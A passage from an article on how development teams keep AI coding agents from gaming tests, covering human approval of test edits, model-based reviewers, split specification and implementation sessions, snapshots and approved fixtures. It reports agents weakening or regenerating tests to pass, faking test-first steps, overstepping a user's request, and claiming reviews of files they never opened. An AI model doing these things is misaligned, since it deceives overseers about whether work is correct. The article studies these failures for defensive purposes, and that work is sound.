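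Both studies used the same public dataset, but Awan's comparison is a better test of whether agents caused the change, because it includes repositories without agents. But it doesn't explain why Yu and colleagues saw approval rise for agents' work and fall for people's. Reviewers may have become more lenient towards agents even if adopting agents didn't change how they review in general.

For locked tests, the cause matters less than how much attention a reviewer has left. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests made with AI received significantly less feedback than those written by people alone. None of these studies measured how well people judge requests to edit a test, so the benefit of this workflow is still an inference.

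The number of requests should at least be manageable. Milanese and colleagues found that about 22% of accepted pull requests involving agents modified an existing test. At that rate, a developer who merges ten pull requests involving agents a day would get about two requests, if each request covered all the test edits in one pull request. That is far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of permission decisions that Anthropic says developers were making each day.

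Teams can protect this attention by removing other prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic let Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, and this reduced prompts by 84%. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. A team could also copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally planting an unjustified test edit among the real requests, and not applying the edit even if someone approves it.

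### A second model as first reviewer

Another model can screen requests before a person sees them and return those that cite no requirement or delete an assertion without explanation. It doesn't get tired. In the test with planted commands, the classifier's blocking rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

The classifier is weak at judging what a person has authorised. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond the user's request, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history.

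Test edits pose the same problem. "Update the shipping tests" permits the agent to edit the files, but it doesn't establish that a 60-euro order should cost 5 euros to ship. A model might treat the instruction as approval for the new price. The sample of 52 is too small for a precise error rate, but the type of error is a good reason to have a person decide expected values.

The model that reviews a test edit should receive the developer's instructions, the original requirement and the diff, but not the agent's argument for the change. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before the classifier reads the record, so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. A monitor in ImpossibleBench made this kind of mistake when it accepted "backward compatibility" as a reason for satisfying a wrong test.

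A model that raises too many objections creates more work for the person it is supposed to help. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' responses to 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews, and 7.3% led to a discussion. Some of the unaccepted reviews may have been correct, but developers still had to spend time on them.

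A sensible arrangement is to let the model send weak requests back to the agent but not approve changes to expected values. The team should also limit how often the agent can try again, or the agent may keep rewording a request until the model lets it through. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, asks the user to decide after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

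## Separate sessions for specification and implementation

When a person approves test edits one at a time, the code usually exists already, a test is failing, and approving the edit is the quickest way to get the agent moving again. A team can avoid some of this pressure to approve by agreeing on the tests before the agent writes any code. To do this, the team splits the task into a specification session, in which the agent may write tests but not production code, and an implementation session with the opposite permissions.

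### States and write permissions

The task is always in one of four states, and the agent's write access depends on which one.

| State | What the agent can write | What must happen before the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Specification session | Test files and test data | The agent submits the tests and names the requirement behind them |
| Test review | Nothing | A person reads the tests, confirms that they fail for the right reason and commits them |
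| Implementation session | Production code, plus scratch tests in a separate folder | The agreed tests and the rest of the suite pass |
| Final check | Nothing | A script restores the committed tests and reruns the suite, and a person reviews the code |

A new requirement or an objection to a test sends the task back to a specification session. The agent can request this switch but can't make it itself, because it could then unlock a test whenever one failed.

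Software outside the model has to enforce the permissions. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the models never write to the project's files. They return proposed changes, and a separate program checks that each proposal fits the current phase before applying it. The test-writing phase allows changes only to test files, production code may be written only after a test has failed, and refactoring may not change the tests. Human approval is optional in this design but required in the workflow above. The paper reports no experiment, so it is useful only as a blueprint.

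Vaughan's *The Agent Testing Lifecycle* gives a simpler recipe for Codex. One agent writes only tests, another writes only production code, and a script blocks any write to a file whose name or folder marks it as a test. Stored expected outputs and test settings may not match those patterns, so a team should add them to the script's block list.

During the review, the person has to find out why each new test fails. Willison warns that a test nobody has seen fail may already pass, in which case it doesn't exercise the new code. But a failure can be meaningless too. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research records, separates tests that expose the missing behaviour from tests that don't compile or that fail because of their environment. For example, if the agent misspells `fee` in a test, the test fails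 whatever the shop charges.

An agent that works alone can fail to check properly that a new test fails before writing the code to pass it. In the Thoughtworks article on test-driven development, Böckeler reports that agents sometimes skipped or faked this step, or wrote so much code in advance that the next test passed immediately.

### How three changes pass through

A refactoring can usually skip the specification session. When the agent moves the free-shipping threshold into a settings file, the existing tests describe the right prices, so the task starts in the implementation session with every test locked. If the suite is too thin to trust, the team can first run a specification session to add tests of the current behaviour, which should pass at once. A person still has to compare these tests with the shop's rules, or the session may lock in an old bug.

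An interface change needs a short specification session. If the function `fee` is to become `shipping_fee`, a script replaces the name in the tests, and the reviewer confirms that no expected value has changed. The tests then fail, as expected, because no function has the new name. The implementation session renames the function and updates everything that calls it.

The changed requirement goes through the whole process. The sales manager writes that free shipping now starts at 75 euros instead of 50. In the specification session, the agent removes the obsolete test `fee(60) == 0` and the tests of the old boundary at 49 and 50 euros. It then proposes four replacements.

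| Proposed test | Result on the old code | Result expected after implementation |
|---|---|---|
| `fee(60) == 5` | Fails, because `fee` returns 0 | Passes |
| `fee(74) == 5` | Fails, because `fee` returns 0 | Passes |
| `fee(75) == 0` | Passes | Passes |
| `fee(80) == 0` | Passes | Passes |

The developer should see exactly two failures, each with a charge of 0 where the test expects 5. The other two tests can't fail yet, but they will fail if an agent raises the threshold too far. The developer checks the expected values against the manager's message to catch a misread threshold before any code depends on it, then commits the four tests and starts the implementation session.

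The agent then changes the threshold, and all four tests pass. But a test in the invoicing folder, which the specification session missed, now fails. It asserts `invoice_total(60) == 60` because an order of 60 euros used to ship free. The correct total is now 65. The agent can't edit the test, so it reports the conflict, names the new shipping rule and ends the session with its code in place.

A second specification session changes the expected total to 65. The team should run this session on the project as it was before implementation began, so that the agent must work out the total from the shipping rule and can't copy it from the new code's output. The developer reads the one changed line, commits it, and lets the implementation resume.

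Such returns will be common, because agents often overlook tests that a change affects, as Shang and colleagues found. The team therefore needs a rule for when an agent should stop trying. Hasanli and colleagues allow three repair attempts, and fewer if the same failure repeats. In Vaughan's *The Three Layers of Agent Testing*, a task goes back to a planning agent after three failed attempts, and that agent can break the task down differently or flag it for a person. If the new plan changes a test, a person should review that test again.

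### What the separation adds

The main benefit of separate sessions is that the agent writes the tests before the implementation exists. There is no new code output to copy yet, so the agent has to take the expected values from the requirement. It can still misread the requirement, but a bug introduced later can't influence the tests.

Separate sessions also make tampering easier to detect. Once the developer has committed the tests, any difference in those files at the end of the implementation session is unauthorised, whatever explanation the agent gives. The reviewer doesn't have to judge each edit while the agent waits, as the approval workflow requires.

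These benefits depend on a person reviewing the tests between the two sessions. If one agent writes the tests and another starts coding from them immediately, the tests are still fixed in advance, but nobody has checked that they describe what the business wants.

### Where the separation breaks down

A test has to call a function by name and pass it inputs, and sometimes nobody knows the name or inputs until the code takes shape. When the shop starts delivering abroad, a test of `shipping_fee(60, "home")` commits the project to a function that takes the order value first and the country second. The developer can decide this in advance and add a stub, a placeholder function that returns a fixed value. The tests then fail on their assertions, not because the function is missing. If the design is still unclear, the agent can write a trial version that the team throws away before the specification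 session.

The agent may also specify too much, for example by requiring `fee` to read the settings file exactly once. The reviewer should check which part of the requirement each assertion follows from, and delete any assertion that doesn't follow from the requirement.

Some facts emerge only during coding, as the invoice total did. *TDD-Agent* suggests how much ignoring them can hurt results. In its experiment on 455 functions from eight Python projects, the agent wrote its own tests before the code. GPT-5-mini solved about 70% of the tasks when the tests stayed frozen and 78% when it could revise both tests and code. Nobody had reviewed the frozen tests, and a reader might have caught many of their errors. The result is therefore a good argument for a return path, but a weaker one for leaving tests unlocked.

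The hardest problem arises when both sessions misread the task in the same way. Liang and colleagues warn that separate roles don't guarantee independent reasoning, because the roles may share a model or an incorrect specification. In most of the TDD-Agent experiment's failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones, because the code and the agent's tests were based on the same incomplete understanding of the task. Using a different model for each session may help, but two models can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and only someone who knows what the shop intended can say which reading is correct.

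The implementation agent can also misread correct tests. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, the model Qwen3.6-27B followed two rules every time when it received them in words, but switched correctly between them in 60.6% of cases when it received them only through tests. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 43% to 77%, but it is a good reason to give the implementation session the manager's message as well as the tests.

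### Whether writing tests first helps an agent

People who recommend this workflow often conflate two claims. One is that an agent writes better code if it writes the tests first. The other is that a human checkpoint between the phases protects the tests. Most of the research is about the order of work and involves no checkpoint.

Results on whether writing tests before code helps are mixed, and the gains are small. TDD-Agent compared a prompt that asked for tests before code with the same prompt without that request, using 224 short programming problems. The request raised the success rate by 1.7 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 1.0 for a Qwen model and 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

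*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) compared writing the test first with writing the fix first on 120 real bugs at Google. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro had to deliver a fix and a test that reproduced the bug. It was told to write the test first, to write the fix first, or to choose its own order, and it made 20 attempts at each bug under each instruction. It produced working fixes for a similar number of bugs under all three instructions, and for slightly more when it chose the order. When it could choose, it edited a test first in only a quarter of the attempts in which it edited anything.

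Böckeler tried the full test-driven cycle on three small new programs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing one failing test at a time and then the code to pass it. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the results without knowing which method had produced them. It found no clear improvement in quality from the cycle and more often than not ranked the programs written without it higher. After reading the records later, Opus suggested that this was because agents not told to use the cycle designed the whole program before they started, while the test-driven agents built up a design from many small decisions and rarely revisited it. One test-driven run added a headcount into a total in dollars and wrote a test that expected the wrong sum.

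The test-driven runs used about 3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) on the medium task, 5 times as many on the largest and 8.5 times as many on the smallest. Those counts include cached text, which costs less to reread, so the difference in price would be smaller. The sample was tiny, and Böckeler left the definition of quality almost entirely to Opus.

The extra tokens probably come from the one-test-at-a-time cycle rather than from writing tests early. Böckeler also ran the medium task twice with an instruction to write the tests first but without the small steps. One run used about 620,000 tokens and ranked second out of six, and the other used about 270,000 and ranked fifth. The runs with no test-first instruction used 700,000 to 770,000. A specification session that produces a whole set of tests is closer to these test-first runs than to the full cycle, so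 a team shouldn't assume that it will use three to eight times as many tokens.

A larger comparison also gives little support to simply telling an agent to use test-driven development. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, under 26 prompts. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort settings and scored it by the share of runs that passed every hidden test. The prompt with no extra instructions scored well above average. "Use test-driven development" scored poorly, as Luu had predicted with 55% confidence.

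Luu attributes this to agents applying a named technique superficially or writing the tests they would have written anyway. One agent, for example, tested a feature that handles four data streams by supplying four identical ones, so its test would miss any bug that swapped them. An attentive reviewer could catch that mistake, but the experiment had no reviewer.

The most discouraging figure comes from *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026), which tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs that people have checked are solvable. *TDAD* counted regressions, meaning tests that passed before the agent's change and failed after it. One version of the agent had ordinary instructions, another was told to follow test-driven development, and a third also received a test map, a text file listing which tests relate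 to which source files.

| Result | Ordinary instructions | Test-driven instructions | Test-driven instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Regressions | 562 of 9,245 tests (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions crowded out information about the project, and that the agent attempted more ambitious changes without knowing which tests they endangered. But the rise to 9.94% depends on very few cases, as four patches account for 683 of the 799 regressions. On two of those four tasks, the agent with ordinary instructions produced no patch, so it could not break anything. The share of patches that broke something hardly differed between the three versions. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests and say that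 leading models may not show the effect.

The test map is still worth copying. It takes little effort to give an implementation session a list of the existing tests that its changes are likely to affect, and the same list would help a specification session find the invoice test before coding starts.

Liang and colleagues report two more comparisons, both with Claude Haiku 4.5 and reusable instruction files for test-driven development. One file raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks, and the other lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten. Each difference is a single task. Willison's advice to use test-first development may still suit a developer who reads the tests, but these studies show no reliable benefit from giving that instruction to an agent working alone.

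### Whether a checkpoint protects the tests

The best evidence on the checkpoint is indirect. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, built a system at Carnegie Mellon University that starts from a fixed set of tests and tries to make them pass. (Han and colleagues presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics.) It divides the work among four sub-agents, each with one job:

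- Generate Tests writes tests that reproduce the bug, if no person has supplied any.
- Explore Files reads the project and proposes a patch, but can't edit files itself.
- Revise Patch corrects a patch that doesn't fit the files it is meant to change.
- Debug One examines a single failing test with a debugger and writes a report for the next attempt.

The system bars patches from the test folders, and no sub-agent can change the tests once the coding phase starts. With GPT-5 writing code against tests written by the projects' own developers, it solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests and nobody reviewed them, the success rate fell to 68.0% and the average cost per task rose from $1.01 to $4.12. Han and colleagues found that the system solved 93.3% of the tasks on which every generated test was valid, meaning that it failed before the developers' real fix and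 passed after it. That is close to the rate with human-written tests.

So the quality of the tests mattered far more than who wrote them, and a reviewer who could turn invalid tests into valid ones would help a great deal. The gap of 26 percentage points is a generous estimate of that benefit, because the tasks with entirely valid tests may have been easier to begin with. The human-written tests also decided the score, so a system given those tests had the exact criteria it would be judged on. The developers had written them to accompany a finished fix, when they already knew the interface, and that information is often unavailable in a specification session.

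Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern at Google. When the agent finished an attempt and its test failed on the buggy code but passed on its own fix, only 45–53% of those fixes also passed the developers' test. The share rose to 86–89% when the agent's test was valid judged against the developers' fix. Seeing a test fail and then pass therefore leaves a lot of doubt about the fix, so a reviewer has to read what the test asserts.

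Test gaming was rare in TDFlow. Three programmers inspected 800 runs for signs such as weakened assertions, skipped tests and hard-coded answers, and counted a run as gaming if at least two of them flagged it. They found seven cases. Han and colleagues credit strict prompts, limited file access and the ban on patches to test folders, but didn't test these measures separately.

Nearly all the agents in those runs had an honest way to succeed, because the supplied tests were right. Gaming was far more common in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradicted the task. When a test is wrong, TDFlow can't correct it or stop early, so it keeps trying until it reaches its limit of ten rounds. The return to a specification session is meant to handle wrong tests, but none of these experiments included one.

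They also didn't measure how many bad tests a person catches when reviewing an agent's tests before coding. The case for the checkpoint relies on TDFlow's result that valid tests lead to correct code, and on the assumption that people can recognise invalid ones. That assumption is reasonable for four assertions about shipping charges, but much less so for several hundred lines of test code. Böckeler has stopped telling agents to write tests first and is trying approved scenarios instead, in which a person confirms readable examples of the program's behaviour and must approve them again if they change.

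## Re-approving snapshots and approved scenarios

A reviewer can check four assertions about shipping charges in a minute or two, but some output, such as a web page or a long report, would take hundreds of assertions to describe. Developers often test such output by comparing it with a stored copy, called a snapshot or golden file. When the output is supposed to change, a single command replaces the copy, which makes legitimate updates quick but also makes it easy to accept a bug.

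### From the first run to an update

Suppose the shop prints a receipt for each order. Jest's *Snapshot Testing*, the guide to this feature in a popular testing tool for JavaScript, shows how a programmer could test the receipt without writing an assertion for every line. The test produces the receipt for a 60-euro order and calls the function `toMatchSnapshot()`. The first time the test runs, Jest stores the receipt in a separate file:

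```
Order      60.00
Shipping    0.00
Total      60.00
```

On every later run, Jest produces the receipt again and compares it with the stored text. The test passes if they match; otherwise it fails and Jest prints the difference. The developer then fixes the code if the change is a bug, or updates the snapshot if the change is intended, which makes the new receipt the expected one.

The right response depends on the requirement, as it does with an ordinary assertion. A 5-euro shipping charge on this receipt is a bug if free shipping starts at 50 euros, but correct if the threshold has risen to 75.

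The first snapshot needs a check too, because the program may already be wrong when Jest stores its output. ACCU's *UI Development with BDD and Approval Testing* describes a stricter version of the technique, in which a person reads the first output and stores it as "approved" only if it is correct. Jest skips this step and passes a new snapshot automatically. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, note that the same happens if someone deletes an old snapshot. Jest stores the current output without checking it, so an agent can make a failing test pass by deleting its snapshot file.

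### One command that accepts everything

The command `jest --updateSnapshot` replaces every failing snapshot with the program's current output. Jest's guide warns developers to fix any bugs first, or the command will store the faulty output as correct. The documentation for Deno, a program for running JavaScript, also warns that its update command "happily records bugs as the new expected output".

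Snapshots are the easiest kind of test to game. To game an ordinary test, an agent has to find the assertion and write a new value, but the update command does both for every failing snapshot at once. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive. Suppose it raises the free-shipping threshold correctly but also introduces a bug that adds the shipping charge twice. The receipt for a 60-euro order now shows a total of 70 euros. Because the agent expected this receipt to change, it runs the update, which saves the wrong total as the expected value.

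A lock on the test code doesn't prevent this, because the expected receipt is in another folder and can change while the line that calls `toMatchSnapshot()` stays the same. Developers have to lock the snapshot files as well. For short output, they can use Jest's inline snapshots, which put the expected text in the test file, so one lock covers both.

tfplan2md's *Update Test Snapshots*, an instruction file for agents from a small open-source project, shows how bulk updates can become routine. It directs the agent to a script that deletes all the project's snapshots, runs the tests to create new ones, and runs the tests again to confirm that they pass. Unless the output is unstable, the second run is bound to succeed, because it compares the output with a copy made moments earlier.

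The file says to always allow this script because it changes only snapshots, not production code. But those snapshots are the project's expected results, so changing them deserves more care than the file suggests. It does forbid updating snapshots without understanding why they changed, and it requires a review of the differences before committing. The script reminds the agent to do the review but doesn't enforce it.

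Agents have regenerated snapshots on a large scale in at least one project. Qi and colleagues studied performance fixes and found that Codex had touched 853 test files. About 85% were existing files that it modified, and most of those were regenerated golden files in one project, the programming language Mochi. In one fix, Codex made Mochi's virtual machine use specialised instructions for integers and for decimal numbers. The only test change renamed instructions in six golden files, for example from `Add` to `AddInt`.

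That update seems legitimate, since the fix was meant to produce the new instructions. But the golden files confirm only that the instructions are present, and no test measured whether they made programs faster. Because so many of the files come from one project, the figure doesn't show how often Codex regenerates snapshots elsewhere.

### What snapshots add, and what reviewers find hard

A team that bans snapshots would avoid these risks but probably catch fewer bugs. In an October 2026 study, Fujita and colleagues identified 340 JavaScript projects that used Jest snapshots. Where they could, they measured how many mutants (deliberately inserted faults) each project's suite detected with all its tests, with only the snapshot tests, and with only the other tests.

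The median score was 36.5% with all the tests and 28.8% without the snapshots, so the tests detected about 1.3 times as many mutants when snapshots were included. The two kinds of test often caught different faults. At the median, 9.5% of the mutants made only snapshot tests fail, 9.9% made only other tests fail, and 12.4% made both fail.

These results come from only 51 of the 340 projects, because the mutation tool works only when every test passes and it can parse the code. They also don't show that snapshots are better than ordinary assertions, since adding almost any tests will catch more faults.

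A bigger problem for locked tests is that the tool counts a mutant as detected whenever a test fails. A failing snapshot protects the program only if someone recognises the bug and fixes it. If a developer or agent runs the update command instead, the test passes and the bug stays in the code. The factor of 1.3 therefore describes what the tests can detect when someone reads the differences properly.

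Fujita and colleagues also surveyed 60 practitioners with experience of snapshot testing. Of these, 28.3% said large or numerous results were hard to review or interpret, and 21.7% mentioned false positives, meaning failures when there was no bug. Ten people (16.7%) mentioned overlooking problems or updating snapshots by accident, and the same number praised how easy snapshots are to update. One respondent wrote that large snapshots end up being "ignored or updated without thought".

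Respondents answered open questions, so these shares include only people who mentioned a problem unprompted. The response rate was also low, with 66 replies to 1,159 invitations. Still, the complaints match the risk from agents, which can produce many changed snapshots in one session.

Fujita and colleagues cite their earlier study of 569 projects, in which 8.2% of commits updated snapshot files. If a person has to accept each update, the requests need to be short and clear, or approval fatigue will soon make the check worthless.

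### Separating new output from accepted output

Developers can start by having the build server compare snapshots without updating them, which Deno recommends doing by running the tests without the update option. If a pull request changes the output, the run fails until its author commits new snapshots, and reviewers can then see the old and new output side by side. Jest also does not write snapshots on a build server unless someone explicitly requests an update.

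This stops the server from accepting new output on its own, but an agent can still update the snapshots during its session and commit them with the code. The output will then match the snapshots when the server runs the tests. A team also needs to have someone review the snapshot files, for example by assigning them an owner on GitHub.

Developers can also update fewer snapshots at a time. Jest can limit an update to tests whose names match a pattern, and its interactive mode goes through the failures one by one, letting the developer update or skip each snapshot. testthat, a testing package for R, keeps a changed snapshot as a separate `.new` version. One command accepts the new versions, another deletes them, and a third opens a visual comparison. The developer can limit each command to particular files, but the first accepts everything by default.

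Testthat suits a locked suite because an agent can produce new output without overwriting the approved version. But the agent must not be able to run the accept command, or it could approve its own work.

JupyterGIS, a mapping tool, restricts who can request updates to its stored screenshots. According to JupyterGIS's *UI tests*, a contributor comments "please update snapshots" on a pull request, and a bot regenerates the screenshots. If the contributor doesn't have permission, the bot responds with a thumbs-down and leaves the screenshots unchanged.

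The permission check applies only to the bot. The same guide explains how to copy new screenshots into the project by hand in an emergency, and recommends a Claude Code plugin that can update them from failed runs on the build server. A team that wants to stop agents from updating screenshots without permission would have to protect the screenshot files too. Permission to request an update doesn't imply approval of the result, so JupyterGIS tells contributors to check the changed screenshots carefully before merging.

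### An order of work for the agent

Deno's documentation describes a sensible routine for a human developer, who updates the snapshots, reads the differences and then commits them. It is safer for an agent to update the snapshots last, because once they match, every test passes and no failure prompts the agent to explain what changed.

The agent should first run the tests without updating anything and save the new output beside the approved output. It should then group the differences by cause, link each group to a requirement, report any change it can't explain, and stop for review. A person accepts or rejects each group, and a script copies only the accepted output into the approved files. The agent then fixes the code behind the rejected differences and runs the tests again.

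Suppose the shop has raised its threshold to 75 euros and 45 snapshots now fail. The agent might report three groups:

| Snapshots | What changed | Agent's explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 receipts for orders from 50 to 74 euros | Shipping rose from 0 to 5 euros, and the total rose by 5 | The sales manager's new threshold | Accept |
| 30 web pages | The footer now reads "Free shipping from 75 euros" | The same requirement | Accept |
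| 3 receipts for orders above 75 euros | The total changed from `80.00` to `80` | None found | Reject |

The developer doesn't need to read all 30 pages in full, because a script can check the new footer just as it can check a renamed function. The three receipts in the last row have lost their decimal places, which is unrelated to the new threshold. A bulk update would have accepted this bug along with the 42 correct changes.

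### Expected behaviour as readable data

Grouping the differences helps only if the reviewer can tell whether the new output is right. *Approved Fixtures*, from Lada Kesseler and colleagues' catalogue Augmented Coding Patterns, recommends designing the test files to address this problem. The catalogue, which covers ways to program with AI, credits the idea to Ivett Ördög.

An approved fixture is a short file that contains an input and the expected output, in a format that suits the subject. A separate program, the runner, reads the file, runs the code on the input and checks the result. After checking the runner once, a person can add or review tests by working only with the fixtures. In one of the catalogue's examples, the fixture lists the items in a customer's cart, the calls the program should make to other services, and the final price. Another shows a grid of dots and hash marks before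 and after one step of the Game of Life, a simple simulation, so the reviewer can compare two pictures.

skills.sh's *BDD with Approval Tests*, Kesseler's instruction file for agents, sets a demanding standard for readability, which is that someone should be able to judge a fixture in less than five seconds. It also tells the agent to write the fixture before the code. This is an important difference from an ordinary snapshot, which starts as a copy of what the program already does. Jest's guide says that writing snapshots by hand is possible but usually impractical. A fixture is short enough to write from the requirement, so a team can agree on it in a specification session.

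Vaccari (2026), in *A Harness for Behaviour*, applies the same idea to tables. An agent builds the test runner and drafts a table of inputs and expected results, which a person then checks and completes. In the talk's opening example, two tests of a web service that greets its users take about ten lines of code each. Written as data, each test needs only the requested address and the expected greeting. Vaccari wants tests to be data partly because this makes it easy to spot when an AI changes them.

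A table also makes assertions harder to weaken. If the shipping column accepts only a number, an agent can't replace 0 with "0 or more". Augmented Coding Patterns' *Constrained Tests* recommends storing tests in a format whose parser (the part of the runner that reads the file) can reject any test without an expected result. The agent could still change a number or delete a row, but a reviewer would see either edit immediately.

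A table that is easy to read can still contain wrong numbers. One table in Vaccari's talk illustrates a rule for restocking a shop. If an order takes the stock below a safe level, the shop should restock to twice that level. In one row, the safe level is 10, the stock falls to 9, and the table expects the shop to order 20 more items. Read literally, the rule requires only 11. The author may have meant that the shop should always order twice the safe level, in which case the number is right and the wording of the rule is wrong. The rule and the numbers are next to each other, so a reviewer can find the conflict, but only by doing the subtraction.

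Ördög calls the wider approach "approved scenarios". Böckeler tried it and describes, in the Thoughtworks article, a runner built for each application that displays scenarios in a form that is easy to reason about. The user checks a scenario thoroughly and then freezes it, and any later violation needs a new approval. Böckeler calls this "semi-manual testing". Building each runner takes work, though an agent can do much of it, and the approach still depends on the user's attention. The evidence for it is practitioners' experience, and no experiment has measured whether it reduces test gaming.

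### A shipping fixture through a requirement change

The shop could keep its delivery rules in one fixture file. The file starts with the rule, "Orders of 50 euros or more ship free; other orders cost 5 euros to ship." Below that, it lists the expected shipping charge and total for orders of 49, 50, 60 and 80 euros. A developer has checked these rows, and a script has stored the file's digital fingerprint.

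When the sales manager raises the threshold to 75 euros, the agent drafts a new version from the manager's message before it changes any code. The approved file stays as it is. The developer sees this comparison:

| Order value | Approved shipping and total | Proposed shipping and total | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5 and 54 | Row removed | No longer next to the threshold |
| 50 | 0 and 50 | 5 and 55 | Below 75 |
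| 60 | 0 and 60 | 5 and 65 | Below 75 |
| 74 | No row | 5 and 79 | Just below the new threshold |
| 75 | No row | 0 and 75 | Exactly at the new threshold |
| 80 | 0 and 80 | 0 and 80 | Unchanged |

The table also makes a stale test, such as the 49-euro row, easy to notice.

After the developer accepts the new version, the script replaces the approved file and stores a new fingerprint. On the old code, the rows for 50, 60 and 74 euros fail, as they should. The agent then changes the threshold but mistakenly gives free shipping only to orders over 75 euros. The runner reports a total of 80 euros for a 75-euro order, instead of the 75 euros in the fixture. The agent can't change the fixture, so it has to correct the code.

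While doing so, the agent notices that customers can use vouchers. If someone uses a 10-euro voucher on an 80-euro order, the requirement doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to the original 80 euros or to the 70 euros left to pay. The agent can draft a row for this case, but the manager has to supply the answer. The manager decides that the threshold applies after the discount, so shipping costs 5 euros and the customer pays 75. The developer checks the new row and re-approves the fixture. The agent can then implement the voucher rule.

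### Large differences, unstable output and editable runners

The method fails when the differences are too large to read. Fujita and colleagues describe a test that drags a slider and checks its position. The stored snapshot is about 250 lines long because it contains the surrounding page and its styling. A second version stores only the slider's position, `0px`. A reviewer can check this at a glance, and restyling another part of the page won't make the test fail.

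Deno likewise recommends storing only the relevant part of a large output, because reviewers tend to approve snapshots of several thousand lines without reading them. But the test then misses changes in the rest of the output. One of Fujita and colleagues' respondents valued snapshots for catching such changes, which can reveal that an input affects a value nobody had thought to check. A team can store the important values in short fixtures, keep a few larger snapshots, and have someone read the changes to those with the help of a script.

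Snapshots can also fail because the output is unstable. If a receipt contains the current time or a random order number, its snapshot will fail on every run, and developers will get used to updating it. Screenshots can vary with the computer's graphics hardware, operating system and display settings, so JupyterGIS tells contributors to produce them only on its build server. In Fujita and colleagues' survey, 10% of respondents mentioned unstable results.

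Developers can set the clock to a fixed time during a test or replace changing values with placeholders. Jest can accept any date in one field while comparing everything else exactly. But an agent could use the same feature to accept any number as the shipping charge, which would make the check as weak as the assertion `fee(60) >= 0`. The code that removes unstable values can also hide real changes, for example by replacing every amount on a receipt with the word "price". A reviewer should treat changes to this code as changes to the tests.

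The runner is the remaining weak point. If an agent can edit it, the agent can leave every fixture unchanged and still make the tests pass, by skipping a row or reporting success whatever the code returns. The agent might also make the runner calculate the expected answer with the code being tested. Böckeler saw agents make this mistake in ordinary tests, even when told to write the tests first. The catalogue's version of approved fixtures is also risky because the runner rewrites the approval files with the program's actual results. When an agent is used, the runner should write those results to a separate file.

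Checking the runner once is enough only if nobody changes it afterwards, so the lock should cover the runner, its settings and any code that reads or formats the fixtures. The team can also add a deliberately wrong row, such as a shipping charge of 999 euros, and have the build server confirm that the runner rejects it.

Locking the fixtures and runner still doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the listed orders. But a new table row takes only seconds to write, so the developer can add hidden tests, such as rows for orders of 73 and 76 euros, and keep them out of the agent's reach until the final check.

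## Weighing convenience against protection

All three workflows add steps that an unlocked suite doesn't require. Whether those steps are worth the trouble depends on how often agents game tests in ordinary projects, how long the approvals take, and how much damage an undetected bug does.

### What each choice costs

A lock takes up the reviewer's time and can delay the agent. On a long run, the delay may matter more than the review time. If an agent reaches an obsolete locked test at eleven at night and can't continue without changing it, the developer loses a night of the agent's work over a request that takes five minutes to answer in the morning.

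A lock can also leave outdated tests in the suite. When the shop's threshold rises, for example, an agent can add `fee(74) == 5` in a new file but can't remove the stale `fee(49) == 5`. One leftover is harmless, but after a few years a developer may struggle to tell which tests describe the current rules. Agents already modify and delete existing tests less often than people do. Milanese and colleagues found that, in pull requests that changed both code and tests, this gap was wider in projects whose developers modified and deleted tests more often. A lock would probably widen it further, because a stale test doesn't fail and so never prompts a request to change it.

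If the tests stay unlocked, someone has to audit the agent's changes to them. Reading every change takes much of the time the team would have spent approving changes to locked tests, but if the team skips the audit, it may first learn of a regression from a user.

A team could give the audit to another agent, but agents often don't read everything they are asked to review. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such misleading reports as in runs where they covered every file. A team that uses an agent as auditor should give it a list of the changed tests and have a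 script check that it opened each one.

Open tests also make a passing result less informative, because the agent may have changed what the tests check. Locking them makes a pass somewhat more trustworthy, but the code still needs a review. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test* describes a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. Of those that passed the automated tests, the maintainers would have rejected about half. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the share may have fallen since.

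### How often agents misbehave in ordinary work

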